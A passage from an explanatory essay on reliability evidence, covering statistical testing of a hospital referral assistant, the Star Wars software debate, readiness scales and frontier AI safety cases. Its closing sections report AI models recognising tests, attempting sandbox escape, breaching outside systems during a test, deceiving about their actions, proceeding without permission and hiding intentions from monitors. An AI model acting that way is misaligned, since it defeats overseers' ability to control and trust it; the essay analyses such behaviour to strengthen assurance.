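exactly as if the assistant had already passed $m$ more tests. For 95% confidence in a rate below one in 1,000, $m+n$ must be at least 2,995. A prior worth 1,000 failure-free letters therefore cuts the test from 2,995 letters to 1,995.

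To claim this prior, assessors must already be 63% confident that the whole assistant meets the target, since $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. Component tests could justify that figure if, for example, they gave 90% confidence that the parts are good enough and the assessors had 70% confidence in the sideclaim. With 70% confidence in the sideclaim and no other reason to trust the assistant, even perfect knowledge of every part would be equivalent to only about 1,200 letters.

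End-to-end testing still cannot support extreme reliability claims. Littlewood and Strigini show that if assessors know nothing beforehand, a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. To claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand, assessors essentially have to believe in the million hours before testing. A developer's good record is rarely enough to justify such a belief. If a developer has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, an assessor with no earlier opinion would give the next project a probability of success of $11/12$, or about 92%.

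The convenient formula also builds in assumptions that the assessors may not hold. For example, a prior worth 1,000 letters implies a 10% chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, although nobody may have considered that question. Conservative Bayesian inference limits such unsupported detail. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$". Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the method then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

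For tests without a failure, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts the assessors' confidence $\theta$ on $\epsilon$, the highest rate compatible with their statement, and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above the claimed limit $p$, where a failing system is hardest to detect. Confidence after the test is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

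Suppose the hospital's assessors believe, with varying confidence, that the assistant fails on at most one letter in 10,000. To become 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, they need the following tests.

| Confidence before the test | Letters without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 63% | 2,679 |
| 90% | 830 |

The third row shows how much the earlier result depended on the prior's convenient shape. The assessors now have the same 63% confidence in a rate ten times better than the target, yet they need 2,679 letters instead of 1,995. If they are 63% confident only in the target itself, the tests may not raise their confidence at all, because the worst prior puts all the probability at or just above one in 1,000, where tests can't distinguish a good system from a bad one.

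Strong prior evidence can still greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues revisit the 275-million-mile requirement. If assessors are 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple and thoroughly verified backup system, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. With 10% confidence, it rises to 476 million. But if 43 people die in testing, the method requires 79 billion miles even with the 90% prior, for a claim that Kalra and Paddock's approach would support with 5 billion. Bloomfield and colleagues include the method in their safety case templates and likewise find that it can make testing feasible only when prior confidence is fairly high.

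Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the average failure rate. Assessors therefore have to find the worst-case prior again for each claim.

### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the tested system stays the same and that people keep using it the same way. Strigini agrees with critics that this is normally false, but still finds them useful, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under real ones.

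Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death, and its developers then update its software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many death-free miles the new version must drive to support the same reliability claim. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no extra miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

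The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the strong prior belief that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver was about the old version, and the assessors have only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse. A better record for the old version can eventually make the problem harder, because if the old car looks almost perfect, it is easier to believe that the new one is worse.

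*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends this approach to changes in a system's surroundings. A driverless car tested in autumn and winter meets different conditions in spring and summer, so its earlier record does not automatically apply. If assessors have good reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous, they can combine the earlier record with the new one and need less new evidence. The hospital would face a similar question if it tested the assistant in winter, when more letters concern chest infections, and then used it all year.

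When its supplier updates the language model, the hospital has an advantage over the car's developers. It can run all 2,995 stored letters through the new version and compare the answers with those that specialists have already given, which takes little extra work. Singapore AISI recommends keeping such a set for later checks. The letters become less useful each time somebody adjusts the assistant to get them right, so the hospital should also keep some that the assistant's developers never see. As Littlewood and Strigini warn about software fixes, a change that removes one fault can introduce a worse one, and only further testing can give confidence that it has not.

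### A staged release for the referral assistant

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that developers can resolve their uncertainty about a car's safety only by deploying it, but can't justify deploying it while the uncertainty is so large. It proposes basing the decision on a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and a good safety culture. The hospital has the same problem, and a gradual release could follow the order below.

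The engineers would begin with integration tests, joining the document reader to the record retriever, then adding the language model, the checker and the booking software. A few hundred letters are enough to find common mismatches, such as misread patient numbers. The test should also run over a simulated weekend, when the nurse is away and the booking software's 48-hour limit expires.

The next step is to simulate the complete service with several thousand past letters. Singapore AISI advises giving testers the same access as real users and reproducing the system's tools, filters and memory. Testers also need to isolate the simulation so that the assistant doesn't book real appointments. Singapore AISI also recommends checking the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, and deciding which failures are unacceptable even once. The hospital might include missed emergencies among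 these, and compare the remaining errors with those its nurses make. The simulation can't show how doctors and patients would respond to a wrong decision.

The assistant then assigns an urgency to each new letter, while the nurses decide as before, without seeing its answer. If the hospital receives 100 letters each working day, it will have 2,995 of them in six weeks. A specialist reviews the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, since the nurse and the assistant may both be wrong. Collecting 2,995 emergencies for the strongest claim would take about six years at two a day, so the hospital would have to borrow past cases from other hospitals.

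A limited release could begin with one department, with nurses still reading every letter that mentions an alarming symptom. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests how far to go at a time. Without prior knowledge, a system that has completed $t_0$ uses without a serious failure completes the next $t$ with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 3,000 letters without a missed emergency, the probability of missing none in the next 333 similar letters is 90%, but it is only 50% for the next 3,000. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a more careful version of this idea by Bishop and colleagues, in which developers limit the risk at first and expand use as the safe record grows. But results from one department may not apply to another. For example, a skin clinic's letters provide little evidence of how the assistant handles possible strokes.

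After the full release, a specialist could review 20 randomly chosen letters each working day, including those that the assistant marked as routine and nobody questioned. That is about 5,000 letters a year, and a year without an error would support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 1,700 letters. The reviewer should record the software version and whether each wrong urgency was too high or too low. If the supplier replaces the language model in June, the hospital reruns its stored letters and returns to a limited release if the results are worse. It counts the reviews from before and after June separately until it has a reason to combine them.

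## Judging that a system can be built and judging that it will work

The hospital can introduce its assistant one department at a time because it can easily correct early mistakes. A defence against a nuclear attack cannot be introduced gradually, because its first real use would probably be its only one. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs evidence from something other than real use. Early in a project, much of that evidence comes from experts' feasibility judgements.

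In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. Two groups of experts studied whether it was feasible and gave broadly favourable answers. David Parnas, a software engineer in the second group, resigned and argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

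### What the software had to do

The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) summarises the first study, by a team of more than 50 scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA. The largest attack they considered had over 3,000 missiles carrying more than 30,000 warheads. Each missile would burn its engines for a few minutes, then release its warheads and decoys resembling them. The warheads and decoys would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes before re-entering the atmosphere, where the defence might have only 40 seconds left. The planned defence would attack the missiles and warheads in every phase of flight, with weapons in orbit and on the ground.

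Battle-management software would connect the sensors to the weapons. It had to filter the sensor data, keep a record of every object that might be a threat, and tell warheads from decoys. It then had to assign weapons to targets, reassign them whenever the situation changed significantly, check whether each shot had succeeded, and pass data about surviving targets to the next phase. Fletcher's team expected about 10 million lines of code, running on computers that would need no maintenance for ten years and would keep working at reduced capacity when damaged. They thought the software would be harder to develop than the hardware.

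### What the two studies judged feasible

Fletcher's team finished "with a sense of optimism" and called the challenges great but not insurmountable. Formally, they concluded only that they had identified a feasible research programme that would let a later government decide whether to begin engineering work. They did not expect an informed decision before the end of the decade. In the foreword, however, a senior Department of Defense official wrote that he was confident American ingenuity would make the president's vision a reality.

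The summary also contains a small reliability calculation. If a defence has three layers and each lets through 10% of what reaches it, the whole system lets through

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%,$$

or 30 warheads out of 30,000. This treats 10% as each layer's leakage whatever happens in the others. The team argued that any one countermeasure would affect only one phase, but they also planned to pass tracking data from each phase to the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault in the shared data disables all three layers. The expected number of warheads that get through then rises from 30 to about 330. Even that average is misleading, because the outcome would be either 30 warheads or all 30,000.

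The second group was a panel that the programme's own management appointed to study computing for battle management. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concludes that the software could be built with technology that researchers could develop in the next several years. But the panel had seen some of the contractors' proposed designs, and judged that they had enough sensors and weapons but were not feasible, because their software would be too sophisticated to write and too difficult to test. Its favourable verdict therefore applied to designs that nobody had yet worked out. The panel also acknowledged that no analytical method could show whether the software for a given design was feasible, and recommended building several prototypes to find out.

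The panel preferred a decentralised design. Small "battle groups" of satellites would track and attack the missiles near them, using mostly local information and reporting only summaries to higher levels. In the panel's preliminary simulations, weapons that chose their own targets during the first phase needed only about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra shots. It accepted that software of this size would contain errors, so the design also had to limit the damage that any one error could do.

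The panel also proposed decentralisation as the answer to the problem of testing. Only a war could test the full system, but testers could examine each battle group separately and, since the groups were independent, infer that the whole would work. The panel compared this with testing American nuclear missiles. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of those missiles to hit their targets in a war, because a malfunction in one doesn't generally cause a malfunction in another.

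### Parnas's argument

Parnas submitted eight short essays with his resignation in June 1985 and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including eight years on software for military aircraft, and had never objected to defence work before. He based his objections on the characteristics of this particular system.

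The first was that nobody could know the targets in advance. Programmers of weapon-control software have to make assumptions about enemy weapons to decide how the program recognises a target, how often it takes measurements and how it filters out noise. The Soviet Union could make those assumptions false by changing its missiles and decoys, even on the day of the attack. Nobody could predict which of the defence's own computers and communication links would survive, either.

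Parnas had seen software cope with failures of the equipment around it only under four conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear attack. In those cases, the likely failures were predictable from experience, they were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm.

Realistic testing before the first use would also be impossible. Parnas wrote that nobody had ever put a large software system into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions, and that even thoroughly tested military software revealed bugs in battle. Programmers normally repair such bugs in the field. The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. In a war that was over within a couple of hours, there would be no time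 for such repairs.

Component tests would not fill the gap, because software is less predictable between tested inputs than the products of older kinds of engineering. If a bridge sags by 1 cm under 10 tonnes and 2 cm under 20, an engineer can safely estimate the sag under 15. The underlying mathematics is continuous, so small changes in load cause small changes in the result. A program, however, can handle the inputs 10 and 20 correctly and fail completely on 15. Parnas agreed that programmers should divide software into small modules, each simple enough to analyse fully. But the modules would still interact in more ways than anyone could foresee, and the sensors and weapons would each have large programs of their own, which their suppliers would keep changing.

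Mathematical proofs had limits too. The proofs Parnas had seen concerned programs of well under 500 lines, less than a twenty-thousandth of the size Fletcher's team expected. A deeper problem was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a specification for this system that they had reason to trust. If the specification described the wrong decoys, a program proved to meet it would still be designed to detect the wrong ones.

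Parnas did not expect research to make the project workable. He trusted the artificial intelligence of the day, which relied on rules of thumb collected from human experts, even less than ordinary software. Automatic programming would still require a correct specification. Better engineering methods reduced errors, but he had found that their success depended on experience with similar systems, and nobody had built a system like this one.

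### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, responded within weeks. In *Computing for SDI*, a draft dated 28 July 1985, he wrote that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. The requirements were still unknown, so he thought the figure of 10 million lines was as good or bad as any other. Many programs already had parts for emergencies too dangerous or expensive to stage, and engineers had ways to make those parts reliable.

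McCarthy named two such methods. Testers could simulate conditions more demanding than the ones they expected, and mathematicians could prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs. He proposed combining the two by writing the simulated environment as a program that the proofs could also cover. If these methods were not yet good enough, he argued, researchers could improve them while others developed the weapons. He added that the Soviet Union would have its own software problem, because its decoys would depend on programs that were hard to debug, and that the defence could deter an attack without being perfect.

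His precedent was the software that AT&T used when American telephone exchanges became electronic. The July draft says that this program was about as long as the one for SDI and more complex, and that it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. A second draft, *Statement on SDI* (7 August 1985), says that the program had close to 50 million lines, five times as many, and no longer mentions the lack of an end-to-end test. Both drafts were unfinished, so the discrepancy may not mean much, but the precedent needs better documentation before it can support an argument.

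Even if the details are right, the telephone network had an easier task. Its callers were not trying to defeat it, and engineers could still repair it between a failed call and the next one. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) compared SDI with five other complex systems, including the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet, on six properties that make software difficult to design and test. Only SDI had all six, while telephone switching had one fully and another in part.

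Adams's 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, describes a less encouraging precedent from another network, the one that linked American military commands. The network carried messages satisfactorily in routine operation, but during an exercise it slowed down drastically when its operators connected more regional centres. This single case proves as little as McCarthy's, but it shows that a network's routine performance may be a poor guide to its performance under load.

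### Cohen and Seitz at MIT

Later in 1985, in a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that the computing requirements could not be met. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport panel, and Charles Seitz, another panel member, argued that they could.

As Bowyer reconstructs it, Seitz's argument had three premises. Engineers understand hierarchical control well. A hierarchy suits both the flow of information, which becomes more condensed as it moves up, and the physical arrangement of the satellites. A hierarchy also divides the software into modules, which makes the software easier to build and test. Cohen cited the space shuttle as a system whose large, complex software worked. Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch right up to the last second, but a president could not telephone Moscow to postpone a war.

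Bowyer sums up the exchange, in what he calls an oversimplification, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thinks that Parnas's technical argument is essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute it. Bowyer is a little unfair to the panel, since its report does propose a way to test the system, by testing the battle groups separately. The question is whether those separate tests can show that the whole system will work.

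Suppose there are 100 battle groups and each has an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, about 80 will work, and the chance that fewer than 60 do is far below one in 10,000. But if they all run the same software, a decoy that it can't recognise could defeat them all. There might then be an 80% chance that all 100 work and a 20% chance that none does. Tests of a single group would suggest 80% in both cases, so they don't support the crucial assumption that the groups fail independently.

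The Eastport Study Group saw part of this problem and recommended buying hardware and software from several suppliers. But Knight and Leveson found in an experiment published the following year that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. A decoy that fools one supplier's software may well fool another's, especially if both rely on the same intelligence about Soviet missiles. The panel also wanted to keep some coordination between groups, such as preventing too many warheads from reaching one area, and accepted that only simulations could test this. Decentralisation would probably have made the software simpler and limited the effects of ordinary faults, but it would not have protected the system from a mistake that all its designers shared.

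The two sides also had different goals in mind. According to Adams, Parnas took the president literally, while Cohen thought that any progress towards a defence would be a major accomplishment. Both positions make sense, since a defence that stops half the warheads would complicate a Soviet attack but leave nuclear weapons far from obsolete. A later National Academies report on dependable software made the general point that "dependable" has no useful meaning until someone states what the system should achieve and in what environment.

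### Two different claims

"It can be built" and "it will work" also have different logical forms. Let $W(d)$ mean that a system built to design $d$ would stop an attack well enough. The first claim is

$$\exists d\; W(d),$$

which says that at least one such design exists. The second is $W(d^*)$, where $d^*$ is the design that engineers actually built. The second implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, because engineers may build one of the designs that don't work. To rely on the system, a government also needs evidence that makes $W(d^*)$ likely.

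McCarthy defended the first claim, or at least denied that anyone had disproved it, and he was right. Nothing in Parnas's essays shows that a working program is impossible, and a team could write one by skill and luck. Parnas invited people to misread him as arguing otherwise by writing in his introduction that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". But his main conclusion is that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." McCarthy's point about laws of computer science does not address this.

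"Never" is probably too strong as well. Parnas showed that the methods of 1985 could not provide good grounds for trust and that the obvious improvements would not be enough, but he did not show that future evidence could never be enough. His argument was therefore a good reason not to depend on the system but a weaker reason not to do research, and research was all that Fletcher's team had formally recommended.

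One of his reasons holds in any period, however. Reliability depends on the operational profile, which here is chosen by the enemy. Suppose the software can stop 99 of 100 equally plausible kinds of attack. If the enemy picks one at random, the system fails 1% of the time. If the enemy knows about the hundredth kind, the system fails every time. Testers can estimate an average over the attacks they think of, but the defenders need to know about the worst one. McCarthy would presumably reply that an enemy who doesn't know which attack will succeed may be deterred anyway. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the enemy's beliefs rather than about the software.

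Several kinds of evidence could help connect the two claims. Testers could fire groups of real missiles at a working part of the system, with decoys designed by an independent team and kept secret from the programmers. They could publish their simulator's predictions before each live test, which would show whether the simulator can be trusted for cases they can't stage. They could introduce the same fault in several battle groups to see whether it spreads. Adams adds that end-to-end tests should use the actual code rather than an imitation of it, a lesson Boeing later learned with Starliner.

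Others had already raised some of these ideas. The Eastport Study Group wanted several independent simulators, teams of specialists to devise attacks, and tests that fed simulated data to satellites already in orbit. As early as July 1984, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* quoted a Dr. Latham, who called a test of one interceptor against one missile "meaningless" and asked how anyone could test many against many. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* later found gaps between the testing the system would need and the technology expected to be available.

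### What later assessments and tests added

In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) sided largely with the sceptics. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports that OTA found a significant probability that software problems in battle management would cause a catastrophic failure. OTA also warned that Soviet jamming could easily disrupt the communication links. The Heritage Foundation, which supported the programme, rejected both findings. Like the conclusions of Fletcher's team and the Eastport panel, OTA's was a judgement, because there was no complete system to examine. By 1990, according to Adams, some analysts expected the software to exceed 40 million lines, four times the original estimate.

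Tests of interceptors began to provide more direct evidence. Bowyer cites a count of 20 attempts over about 15 years to destroy a target by hitting it with an interceptor. Six succeeded, including only three of the 13 most recent, although later tests may have been harder. No test seriously challenged the interceptor with a manoeuvring target or decoys, or used a real battle-management system to combine data from different sensors. The tests therefore showed that a hit was possible but provided little evidence about the problems that Parnas had raised.

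One dispute from that period closely matches his point about specifications. Nira Schwartz, a former employee of the contractor TRW, alleged that the company knew its software was much worse at telling warheads from decoys than it had told the government. One Pentagon investigator agreed with her that the technology did not work. A team that reviewed the programs found them well designed and said they worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. That conclusion is an assume-guarantee contract whose assumption depends on what the enemy chooses to do.

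By then the expected attack was also much smaller, perhaps a handful of warheads from a country with simple countermeasures. Bowyer notices that people who accept Parnas's argument about the 1980s system often think this smaller defence might work, and suggests they are imagining it built with plenty of spare capacity. Spare capacity helps with random misses, but if the software mistakes a decoy for the warhead, every interceptor will chase the decoy.

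By the end of 2023, the American system for defending against small long-range missile attacks had hit its target in 12 of 21 tests. In 2025 the US government revived the idea of a national missile defence with weapons in orbit, under the name Golden Dome. That year, an American Physical Society study group concluded that reliably defending against even a few relatively simple North Korean missiles remained a daunting challenge, and that many of the hardest problems would probably remain unsolved for at least 15 years. These problems include the physics of sensors and interceptors as well as software, so they do not show that Parnas was right about everything. But four decades of work on the components have not settled whether the complete system would work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

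### Technology readiness levels

Engineers now often judge feasibility on a scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s. Its nine technology readiness levels describe how far a technology has progressed from an idea to regular use. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle. At level 4, a component works in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment. Level 7 requires a demonstration in the actual operating environment, and level 9 means the finished technology has succeeded in real missions.

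The scale is useful because it requires experts to state what somebody has demonstrated. A manager who hears that a sensor is at level 4 knows that it has not yet worked outside a laboratory. But a level applies only to one technology in one environment. Ariane 4's guidance unit was at level 9 on that rocket, but a strict assessor would have given it a lower level for Ariane 5. The levels also record what a technology has achieved, not how often it fails. Similarly, a single success by an AI agent shows little about whether it can succeed repeatedly.

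Most importantly, the components' readiness levels do not cover the connections between them. Assessors sometimes give a system the level of its least mature component. This is more cautious than taking an average, but if every component is at level 9, the system also gets level 9, even if nobody has assembled it. In 2006, Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a separate scale for connections, the integration readiness level. In its later nine-level version, level 1 means engineers have identified an interface, level 6 means the two technologies can exchange and structure the information they need, and level 9 means the connection has worked successfully in real missions.

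The proposal also combines the two scales into a single score for the system. For two components that are both at technology level $T$ and share a connection at integration level $I$, the score works out as

$$\frac{T}{9} \times \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{I}{9}\right).$$

Two finished components at level 9, with a connection at level 1, score 0.56, the same as two prototypes at level 6 that already exchange data at level 6. The scores are equal even though the finished components might fail as soon as somebody connects them, while engineers already know a good deal about how the prototypes work together.

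Critics such as the systems engineer Edouard Kujawski object to the arithmetic behind the combined score. The levels are ranks, so level 6 is not twice as mature as level 3, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. The integration scale is still usable as a checklist. In an assurance case, integration levels could help a reviewer see which connections still lack evidence, but the author would need to report each level separately and describe the tests that support it.

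Even a checklist filled in honestly would have left a gap in the evidence for SDI. Its sensors and interceptors could each have reached high levels in trials, and its interfaces could have reached them with simulated data. For the complete system, level 7 would have required a demonstration in a nuclear war, the environment it was intended for.

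## Component evidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI face a version of Parnas's problem. Nobody can stage the harms they most need to rule out, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. They can test the model by itself, and they can test the surrounding filters, monitors and sandboxes (closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach). They then need an argument from those results to a claim about the system in use. Three types of argument are common.

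| Argument | Component tested | Claim about the system | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model, on tasks that stand in for parts of a harmful project | Nobody can cause serious harm with the system, because the model can't do enough | Users won't get more out of the model than the testers did |
| Safeguards prevent harm | Filters, monitors or sandboxes, against attempts that testers stage | Neither a hostile user nor the model itself can cause serious harm | Real attempts are no harder to stop than the staged ones |
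| The model behaves as intended | The model, in situations that might tempt it to misbehave | The system won't pursue harmful aims of its own | The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |

In their 2026 review of AI safety cases, Lee and colleagues explain why these links are harder to support than those in older industries. Aircraft designers specify what each part should do before they build it, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word fragment, and discover its abilities afterwards. They therefore have no full specification from which to derive tests. Often there is also no agreed right answer, so testers compare the system with whatever it replaces. They can then conclude only that the new system is no worse than the old one, which was never certified itself.

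### The model lacks a dangerous ability

Lee and colleagues mention a published example of this argument, a template for cyberattack risks that Goemans and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed in 2024. Someone using the template first identifies ways a model could add to the risk of cyberattacks, then derives tasks that stand in for each of them and decides how to test the model on those tasks. They then connect the results to the claim that the model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk.

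The tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. Let $c(s)$ be the model's success rate on a task with set-up $s$, meaning a particular combination of prompts, tools and extra training. If $T$ is the collection of set-ups that the testers tried and $D$ is the larger collection that people could use after release, then

$$\max_{s \in T} c(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in D} c(s).$$

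The testers measure the left side, but the safety claim needs a limit on the right side. Suppose they decide that a success rate of 20% would be dangerous, and the best they can get is 8%. The case then needs a sideclaim that no later set-up will multiply the success rate by 2.5 or more. The model's own score can't support this sideclaim, but evidence of how much earlier models improved when users gave them better tools might.

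The choice of tasks is another weak point. Success on every step doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will succeed at the whole task. In a safety case, however, a model that fails at a complete attack may still manage the one step that a human attacker couldn't, so the tests have to cover such steps as well as complete attacks.

Feakins and colleagues find a gap of this kind in the published template. It places evidence directly beneath one claim, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. A reviewer can see the test results but not why they would be enough to support such a sweeping claim.

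The argument also fails once a model is capable enough. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI's models were reaching the highest level of cyber ability in the company's own rules. For such a model, the developer has to argue that something else prevents the harm.

### Safeguards prevent harm

OpenAI's rules already allowed for this change of argument. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. According to eWeek, OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

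*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, is a worked example of the argument. The claim is that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company won't leak sensitive information. Testers build models that try to leak it in an imitation of the real working environment, and the developers measure how often the safeguards stop them. The argument depends on three claims: that the testers' models were as capable at attempting leaks as the real agent could be, that the safeguards will be at least as effective in real use as in the test, and that the developers extrapolated cautiously from the test to the risk of a leak.

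This argument has an advantage over an inability argument because developers don't have to show that the agent is harmless. They assume the worst about its intentions and test whether the safeguards still hold. But the second claim is a sideclaim that connects the test to real use, and the imitation environment alone can't establish it. If employees later give the agent access to a database that the imitation lacked, the measured success rate no longer describes the system in use.

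Safeguards with a high success rate per attempt can also leave a large chance of failure over many attempts. If they stop 99.9% of attempts and an attacker can make 1,000 independent ones, the probability that at least one gets through is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A determined attacker also learns from failures, which makes later attempts more dangerous. A safeguards case therefore needs evidence about how many attempts someone can make before the developer notices and responds.

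### The model behaves as intended

In the third type of argument, the developer claims that the model has no harmful aims. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison of several companies' published plans, quotes Anthropic's pledge to write an "affirmative case". In it, the company would identify the most immediate risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

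For this argument, testers put the model in situations where it would gain from misbehaving and check what it does. They have to assume that the model can't tell these situations from real ones, or that it behaves the same in both. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, the rule of three supports a misbehaviour rate below about 0.3%. But if its recorded reasoning shows that it recognised 900 of the situations as tests, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. Even this limit may be too low, because the model may have recognised some of the other 100 as tests without its recorded reasoning showing it.

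Current models still misbehave in some tests. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, since testers often choose situations that provoke such behaviour, but the result makes it hard to base a whole safety case on the claim that the model won't attempt harmful actions.

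As with the steering networks, a component test that is too weak to justify accepting a system can still justify rejecting it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission.

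### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published its first guidelines for using safety cases during training. They apply to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

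Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists what the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment training.** The team reviews its training data, repairs tasks that a model could cheat on, adjusts the graders, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** The team secures the sandboxes and the research computers that host them, keeps searching for weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what the agents do.
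- **Monitoring.** Live monitors have to catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff have to answer priority alerts within a set time. If nobody does, the training run pauses automatically.

The automatic pause shows how a rule can strengthen the connection between two components. Suppose a monitor detects 98% of dangerous actions, but the people on call respond in time to only 80% of its alerts. The monitor's test would give a result of 98%, but the company would stop only about 78% of the actions. With an automatic pause that always works in time, the company would stop 98%.

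Once the team has written its case, a member of another team searches the argument for defeaters, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI makes this part of performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

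The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants thresholds that block a run if the model recognises too many tests, and that it doesn't want automated graders to see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders saw it, training might teach the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of that reasoning, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment. OpenAI was also still putting them into practice when it published them. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice, but is not sure that it would be enough. A team could also satisfy each of the three headings separately without showing that containment and monitoring would together stop what alignment training had missed. The dissenting reviewer is probably best placed to raise this.

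### Layers that depend on each other

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company combines its protections in four layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. A model moves from research in sandboxes to practical use by employees and then to release to outside customers, with a safety review before each advance. During training, OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gets wider access.

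An incident in July 2026 partly prompted this account. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most internal and external deployments, including all internal ones where they use tools.

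Adding a layer helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the others, as the calculations for redundant channels showed. Alignment and monitoring are not fully independent. OpenAI explains that monitors work better when a model states its intentions in its reasoning, such as an intention to cheat. A model with hidden aims may leave them out. If so, monitoring becomes weaker when alignment has failed, and testers who measure the monitor on a model that openly describes its misbehaviour will overestimate the protection. OpenAI does evaluate how easily monitors can detect each model's unsafe behaviour, during training and before deployment.

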